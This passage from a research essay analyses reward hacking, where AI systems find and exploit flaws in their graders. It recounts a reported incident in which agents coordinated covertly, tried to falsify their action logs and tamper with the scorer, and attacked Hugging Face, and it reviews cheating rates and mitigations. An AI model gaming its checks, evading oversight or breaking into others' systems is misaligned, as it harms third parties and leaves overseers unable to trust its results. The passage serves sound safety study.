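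What a model learns from a rewarded cheat therefore depends on how the prompt presents the cheat as well as on what the grader accepts. That counts against the view that training only teaches the model a particular trick. But researchers do not understand well why inoculation works, and Anthropic recommends combining it with other defences. Højmark and colleagues also describe it as a partial remedy, since a model may still generalize badly.

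Both studies examined models that had already been rewarded for cheating during training. They are evidence that a learned habit of cheating can broaden into something closer to a search for flaws, but they do not show how much rewarded cheating that takes. If a laboratory catches most cheats during training, too few may be rewarded to have this effect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most extensive case of models studying their grader occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a short string of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face,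 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness did not allow anyone to break in. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the proof for any task without breaking into anything. METR believes OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these proofs.

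The agents did not use it, because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof. They spent the following days trying to defeat this check, which did not exist. They worked on replacing the target software with an easier version, falsifying the records of their own actions and tampering with the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, also reports that wanting to understand the scorer was the reason agents most often gave for joining.

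The agents showed all four signs of a search. They reasoned at length about the grader, and they moved to new methods when they believed an existing one would fail. They recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway. At least some of their methods depended on details of this benchmark, so training could hardly have taught those methods in advance.

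The agents' mistake about the scorer strengthens the evidence that they were looking for flaws themselves. A policy that only repeated whatever had earned reward would have submitted the proof. These agents withheld a cheat that would have worked, because they had reasoned about the grader and wrongly concluded that the cheat would fail. A developer cannot count on such errors, but they show that a model can search hard for a flaw and still miss an easy one.

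The 700 attackers are better evidence that agents will join a search than that each would have started one independently, because once a few agents had shared a plan, others only had to read it. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. The agents that exchanged messages were also a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

Earlier training may also have taught some of this behaviour. OpenAI said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Rogero concludes that OpenAI reinforced cooperation in finding exploits, because it kept training the models while they did this. Finding other agents and pooling cheats may therefore have been a habit by July, even if the particular cheats were new. METR did not examine the earlier period or how the behaviour arose.

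The evidence from the incident is also mostly about one model. An internal OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly-persistent" carried out most of the attack, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The investigators could not query the internal model. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents' benchmark task was also to break into software, so attacking another company was closer to their assigned work than it would be for an agent fixing a spreadsheet.

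Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for the other agents. An agent that cared only about its own grade would seem to have no reason to do this. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because other agents recruited them partly from those that had little of their budget left or thought the scorer would reject them anyway.

Attacks of this kind are rare among the transcripts that laboratories have checked. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, about one per 47,000 transcripts, in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among transcripts it had missed. The figure also counts only break-ins, not every attempt to cheat.

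### How much habit could explain

Much of the evidence outside the Hugging Face incident can also be explained without assuming that models have any view about who grades them or how. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* considers the possibility that models learn to pursue apparent success because their training environments reward it, and then do the same in use. Such a model would edit a failing test because a passing test looks like success.

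The pattern of cheating supports this. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks and 2.9% of another, which suggests that the setting brings out the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found that most models cheated more when they had a fuller set of tools, and suspect that this is because developers train models mostly with such tools. Models from different developers also tend to cheat in different ways, as one would expect if each had learned from its own training environments. If models instead looked for the easiest flaw on each task, the way they cheat should depend less on who trained them.

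More capable models do not reliably cheat more either. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, but that the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero cites a study by the programming-tool company Cursor that found a similar trend, except among the GPT models. He also cites a benchmark on which more capable models cheated less. If skill at finding flaws were the main limit on cheating, these results should agree more closely.

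A model can also search for flaws out of habit, however. It can learn to read the grading code whenever it can find it, or to test what a checker will accept, and each time it does so it may find a flaw that no earlier model has used. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to uncover hidden tests may have been a habit of this kind. How the behaviour arose therefore matters less to a developer than whether it is limited to one flaw. She can stop a model from repeating a known trick by closing the flaw it uses, but if the model habitually inspects graders, she has to expect it to find others.

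A prompt that cuts GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% shows only that the model's tendency to cheat depends on wording. The model was equally able to find the cheat under both prompts, so a developer who relies on the prompt has to assume that no later instruction, tool or long run of failures will bring the cheating back.

### Small models and unfamiliar tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from large models trained heavily on programming. Højmark and colleagues used o3 and gpt-oss-120b, and Zhong and colleagues tested leading commercial models and one large open one. Even among these models, GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely on the contradictory repairs that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 of its transcripts to classify. A language model with a few billion parameters might be unable to work out how a grader works from its code, let alone find a way around it.

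Small models can still exploit flaws. A system trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognize which hospital an image came from, because some hospitals had more cases than others. It had no concept of a grader and only picked up a pattern that scored well. The small models that Deng and colleagues trained on programming problems also learned to cheat, but this required only repeated sampling and reward. For such systems, the base rate of a flaw and the amount of training remain the best guide to whether they will find it.

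The evidence about lightly trained models is more limited. The early version of o3 responded much less to beliefs about its grader than the late one did, which suggests that heavy reinforcement learning produces much of this behaviour. But the early version was a large model that had already had some reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how a small model, or one that learned only by imitating examples, would behave.

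The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results from them may not apply to finished products. METR's results partly fill this gap, because METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and still found more cheating than in any earlier public model. There is much less evidence about work that no program can check, such as writing and advice. Redwood Research has the impression that models barely try on such tasks, which would be surprising if they were working hard to impress whoever grades them.

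Finding no cheating is also better evidence of good behaviour for some models than for others. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a future model showed far fewer signs of cheating, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A small system that cannot model its grader probably cannot hide from its monitors either, so a developer can give more weight to a sample in which it never cheats.

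## The cost of assuming too much or too little

A developer seldom knows in advance whether her system will find its grader's flaws, so she has to weigh the consequences of wrongly assuming that it will against those of wrongly assuming that it won't.

### Guarding against an adversary that is not there

If a developer prepares for an AI system to search for flaws in its grader and the system never does, she spends effort on flaws it would not have exploited. She may also discard a grader that works well on ordinary outputs, or reject good outputs because they resemble exploits.

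If a developer rejects every output that a classifier flags as an exploit, the number of good outputs she loses for each exploit she stops depends on how common exploits are. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize answers that exploit a reward model. On coding problems, it misclassified about 5% of honest answers and about 5% of exploits. Suppose the developer filters 10,000 programs using a classifier with these error rates. If only one program is an exploit, she loses about 500 honest programs to stop it. If half are exploits, she loses about 250 honest programs and stops about 4,750 exploits.

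Beigi and colleagues use a classifier to lower the grades of suspicious answers instead of rejecting them. Exploits lost more than 90% of their reward, but high-scoring honest answers also lost about a fifth of theirs. A KL penalty, which is less selective, reduced helpfulness more. When they trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B with this penalty, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers because a user disagreed fell from 67.6% to 53.8%, but its helpfulness score dropped by 9.1 points. With the classifier, the rate fell to 36.4% and the helpfulness score dropped by only 0.6 points.

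### Training for the worst reward

Some methods build pessimism into training. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that a proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. Many different rewards fit that assumption. Max-min training scores each new policy by whichever of these rewards is worst for it, and searches for the policy with the highest score.

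Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let χ² be the average squared relative change in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

For example, a policy might have g = 1 and χ² = 5. If r is 0.9, its true reward is at least 0.03 standard deviations higher than the reference policy's. If r is 0.3, its true reward could be 1.6 standard deviations lower.

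Liu and colleagues compared max-min training with ORPO, an earlier, less cautious method that follows the proxy but penalizes departures from the reference policy. They tested both on the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations from Pan and colleagues, a small gardening game, and a chat model whose grader was a much smaller reward model than the one that supplied the true reward. The table gives gains over the reference policy, which scores zero. The worst-case columns leave out behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

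| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst reward, ORPO | Worst reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Gardening | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chat | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

In the traffic, gardening and chat tasks, max-min training improved true reward by 25%, 27% and 35% less than ORPO did. In the other two tasks, it did better than ORPO. The comparison probably overstates the loss from pessimism, because ORPO ran with the settings that gave it the best true reward, and a developer could not have identified those settings.

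The reference policy scores exactly zero under every reward that the method considers. None of the trained policies in the table beats that in the worst case, so a developer who cared only about the worst reward would have done better not to train at all. But when Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards at each level of correlation, the reference policy had the lowest average in both the traffic and epidemic tasks. Max-min training had the highest average over much of the range of correlations.

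The developer also has to choose r, usually without knowing its true value. At r = 0.1, the most pessimistic setting, the trained policy earned less true reward than the reference policy in all four tasks where the researchers tried a range of settings. In the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy. In the epidemic and insulin tasks, only settings of 0.7 and above did, so no single value worked everywhere. Pessimism only partly explains these losses. Max-min training could always have kept the reference policy, so when a result falls far below it, the training also failed to find the best policy by its own standard.

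Pessimism reduced true reward less when Liu and colleagues limited the rewards that the imagined adversary could choose. In one version, the reward had to be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This version kept 97% of ORPO's gain in true reward in the traffic task and had the highest true reward of any method in the epidemic task. It also beat the reference policy under the worst reward of this kind, but no longer did so when the adversary could use the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from the proxy.

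Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the value of actions whose rewards look unreliable. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and also receives marks from several annotators. If μ is the average estimate, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the estimates and the marks, the action's score with Singha's settings is

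μ / (1 + σ₁ + σ₂).

An action with an average estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 from each source scores 3.3, so the agent prefers an action certain to be worth 4. This protects the agent from overrated traps, but it also steers it away from good actions that are hard to judge.

In a game on a six-by-six grid, the agent's average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0 and it almost stopped visiting the trap, but it learned more slowly and training took two to three times as much computing. This is weak evidence, partly because Singha simulated the annotators and made one of them erratic at the traps, so the warning signal pointed to the flaw by design. Two tables also give very different numbers of trap visits for the same larger grid. Singha reports that the agent learned to reach its goal, but it would also get a return of −4.0 by wandering for all 40 permitted steps, at a penalty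 of 0.1 each, without reaching the goal or a trap.

### Two kinds of attacker

Some people in the security field also criticize excessive caution. *Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a comic essay in which the computer scientist James Mickens mocks threat models, which describe the attackers a system should withstand. He complains that security papers imagine villains with fantastic yet oddly limited powers. In practice, he writes, "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", Mossad being Israel's foreign intelligence service. He argues that nothing will stop Mossad, but that a good password and some care with e-mail will probably stop everyone else.

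Applied to graders, the joke would mean that a few simple repairs are enough to stop a policy that finds flaws by chance, but that no repair will stop a policy clever enough to look for them. Any money spent on repairs beyond the simple ones would therefore be wasted.

Several of Schneier's readers objected that many attackers fall between the extremes. One expected intelligence staff to sell their techniques to criminals and private companies. Another argued that encryption is useful even if it cannot stop an agency from spying on a chosen target, because it makes spying on everyone too expensive. Trained systems fall between the extremes too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days studying their scorer and still failed to use a cheat that would probably have worked. A repair that makes a flaw harder to reach can therefore be worth making even if a perfect searcher would get past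 it.

People often complain that nobody in security work is blamed for false alarms. If a reviewer approves a system and someone breaks into it, her colleagues can blame her, but if she rejects a sound system, they never find out that it was sound. An AI laboratory that punishes only missed flaws gives its staff the same reason to reject usable graders.

Businesses that count both kinds of error often tolerate some fraud. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders and earns $10 on each honest one, while five fraudulent orders cost it $200 each. A strict identity check would prevent that $1,000 loss, but if it also drove away 15% of honest customers, the shop would lose about $1,490 in profit, so it should accept the fraud. The shop can make this calculation because it eventually learns which orders were fraudulent, whereas a developer may never learn which high grades were undeserved.

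### When the exploit goes unnoticed

A developer who underestimates how thoroughly a system will search for flaws in its grader can keep training on exploits without knowing it. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's programs that gamed their tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. The model's success rate on unseen tests also rose, from 31.6% to 37.1%. Someone who looked only at the grades, or even at the success rate on unseen tests, would have thought training was going well.

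Learning to exploit a grader in one task can also change how a model behaves in others. When Beigi and colleagues trained a model to exploit a grader for coding problems, the rate at which it gave in to users who disagreed with correct answers rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it was never rewarded for giving in. A developer who counts only the damaged programs when estimating the harm from a coding flaw will miss this effect.

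Mistakes by a trained model are also harder to absorb because its copies share the same parameters. Suppose a company hires 1,000 programmers, each with an independent 1% chance of being a habitual cheat. It should expect about ten cheats, and the others may catch them. If it instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of having learned to cheat, the expected number of cheats is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. If all 1,000 cheat, there are no honest copies that might notice the problem.

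Such failures matter less in what Christiano calls a low-stakes situation, where no small number of decisions matters much. Developers then have time to notice bad behaviour, collect new data and retrain the system before serious harm builds up, so good average performance is enough. Sorting customer e-mails is probably low-stakes, since staff can redirect any that the model missorts. Running an agent that can delete a company's backups is not, because one action could do lasting damage.

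When stakes are low, developers can tolerate rare failures by the policy, but not a grader that the policy has learned to exploit during training. If the policy once cheated in one of 10,000 attempts and now cheats in one of three, its average performance is bad too. Retraining helps only if someone notices the cheating and corrects the grader. The setting is no longer low-stakes if the system can disable its overseers or its own retraining within a few actions.

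### Deciding whether to harden a grader

Suppose that hardening a grader costs 5, an exploited flaw costs 100, and hardening prevents 80% of exploitation. Let q be the probability that the system would exploit the flaw if the developer did nothing. Her expected cost is 100q if she leaves the grader alone and 5 + 20q if she hardens it. Hardening therefore pays when

q > 5 / (0.8 × 100) = 6.25%.

The threshold falls in proportion as the stakes rise.

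| Cost of an exploited flaw | Hardening pays if exploitation is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.625% |
| 10,000 | 0.0625% |

At the top of the table, the developer can reasonably wait until she sees a flaw cause trouble. At the bottom, she would need about 4,800 training runs with no exploits to be 95% confident that q was below the threshold. Since nobody can run that many, she has to harden the grader or find another argument that exploitation is extremely unlikely. When the stakes are high enough, comparing expected costs leads to nearly the same decision as the worst-case assumption.

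The cost of hardening should include any loss in performance. If hardening also makes honest answers lose rewards worth 3, the total cost is 8 and the threshold rises from 6.25% to 10%.

Hardening may also be less effective against a system that looks for flaws itself. Suppose such a system has a 90% chance of exploiting the grader, but closing the known flaw would prevent only 5% of exploitation because the system would usually find another. Hardening would then save 4.5 on average and cost 5. Patching one flaw achieves little here, as in Shlegeris's example of a misaligned AI with many methods to choose from. The developer would do better to limit the damage an exploit can do or the system's access to the grader.

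All of this depends on q, which she rarely knows. If she thinks q is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, hardening is the better choice, at an expected cost of 10.1. If she could first find out which value was right, she would harden only if q were 50%, and her expected cost would fall to 8. A perfectly reliable test would therefore be worth up to 2.1, and an imperfect one less.

### Testing which assumption fits

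The most direct test is to compare the grader with a better one that training never uses, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. Even if both scores rise together, the two graders may share a blind spot, or the better grader's scores may start to fall only later in training. Experts can also miss rare cheats if they check too few outputs. If they check 300 passing programs and find no cheats, up to 1% of passing programs could still be cheats at 95% confidence.

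A developer can also plant a flaw in the grader and see whether training finds it. Because she knows which outputs exploit it, she can measure its base rate beforehand and count the exploits exactly. A single run can easily miss the flaw by chance. If the flaw's base rate is one in 100,000 and a run grades 76,800 answers, as in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the policy has a 46% chance of never producing the exploit. The chance that five such runs all miss it is only 2%. Even if all five miss it, the grader may have real flaws that are more common, or that training can reach in small rewarded steps. The developer should discard the policies trained in the test, since they may have learned to cheat more generally.

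Another test is to close a flaw that training has already exploited, and then train again. Beigi and colleagues did something similar when they retrained their reward model on exploits they had found, then trained a new policy against it. With Llama-3.1-8B, 32.3% of programs gamed the tests, compared with 56.9% under the original reward model and 3.8% before reinforcement learning. They think a policy can eventually find a way around a one-time repair. The remaining cheats could also mean that the repair had not fully closed the original flaws. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the cheats from the two training runs.

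If cheating doesn't return after a repair, the new run may have been too short to reach a rarer flaw. A run that starts from a fresh policy tests whether training will find another flaw, while one that starts from a policy that had already learned to cheat tests whether that habit will lead to one.

Finally, a developer can train an attacker against a frozen copy of the grader, which is how Beigi and colleagues found their exploits. Their attacker is a language model rewarded for getting a high score from the reward model and for evading the classifier. The classifier takes the reward model's internal activity as input and trains on the attacker's latest exploits, so each has to keep adapting to the other. The researchers then freeze the classifier and use it to lower suspicious grades while they train the actual policy.

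An attacker's success shows that a determined search can find a flaw, but ordinary training might never reach it. In this case, an attacker trained on all three kinds of task gamed 60% of coding problems, and a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gamed 61%. The attacker also had to avoid the classifier, which may have held it back. For these graders, whose flaws were easy to reach, assuming an adversary would have given about the right forecast.

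An attacker's failure is less informative, because a stronger or longer search might have succeeded. In this study, a KL penalty also kept the attacker's answers close to normal language, so it was unlikely to discover that a grader accepts a lone opening brace. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may also miss failures caused by faults in human raters' preferences, because it learned what honest answers look like from the answers those raters preferred.

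### A small model and an agent with tools

Suppose a developer uses best-of-16 selection with a small language model. If she checks 10,000 ordinary answers and none exploits the grader, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the model's answers would. A set of sixteen answers would then include an exploit less than 0.5% of the time. Selection does not change the model, so this estimate stays valid as long as the tasks remain similar.

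The other tests take little effort here. She can put a known exploit among the 16 candidates to see whether the grader ranks it first, and after closing a flaw she can grade the same candidates again. Training an attacker is less useful, because it may find exploits that the small model would almost never write. She should fix any that are easy to fix, but they are not a good reason to discard the grader.

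With a 0.5% chance of exploitation, hardening the grader for a single selection would be worthwhile only if an exploit cost more than 1,250. But one repair can protect many selections. Over 1,000 of them, she might expect up to five exploits at a cost of 100 each, which would easily justify spending 5 on hardening, even without an adversary.

Long reinforcement learning of an agent with tools is a harder case. A clean sample from before training is weak evidence of what the agent has learned by the end, so the developer has to repeat the comparison with a better grader throughout training and keep that grader where the agent cannot read or change it.

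A planted flaw is a less reliable test for an agent that searches for flaws, because the agent may recognize the trap and keep looking for other flaws. A developer can learn more by closing a flaw. If the agent then works out a new exploit that depends on details of the task, that is one sign that it is searching, and the developer should no longer expect individual repairs to prevent most exploitation.

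An attacker's failure to find flaws in the grader offers little reassurance unless the attacker is at least as capable as the agent and has the same tools and as much time. Even then, the agent may become more capable than the attacker as training continues. The developer would then have to repeat the test with a stronger attacker, and until she has one, she cannot use the earlier result to justify giving the agent more access.
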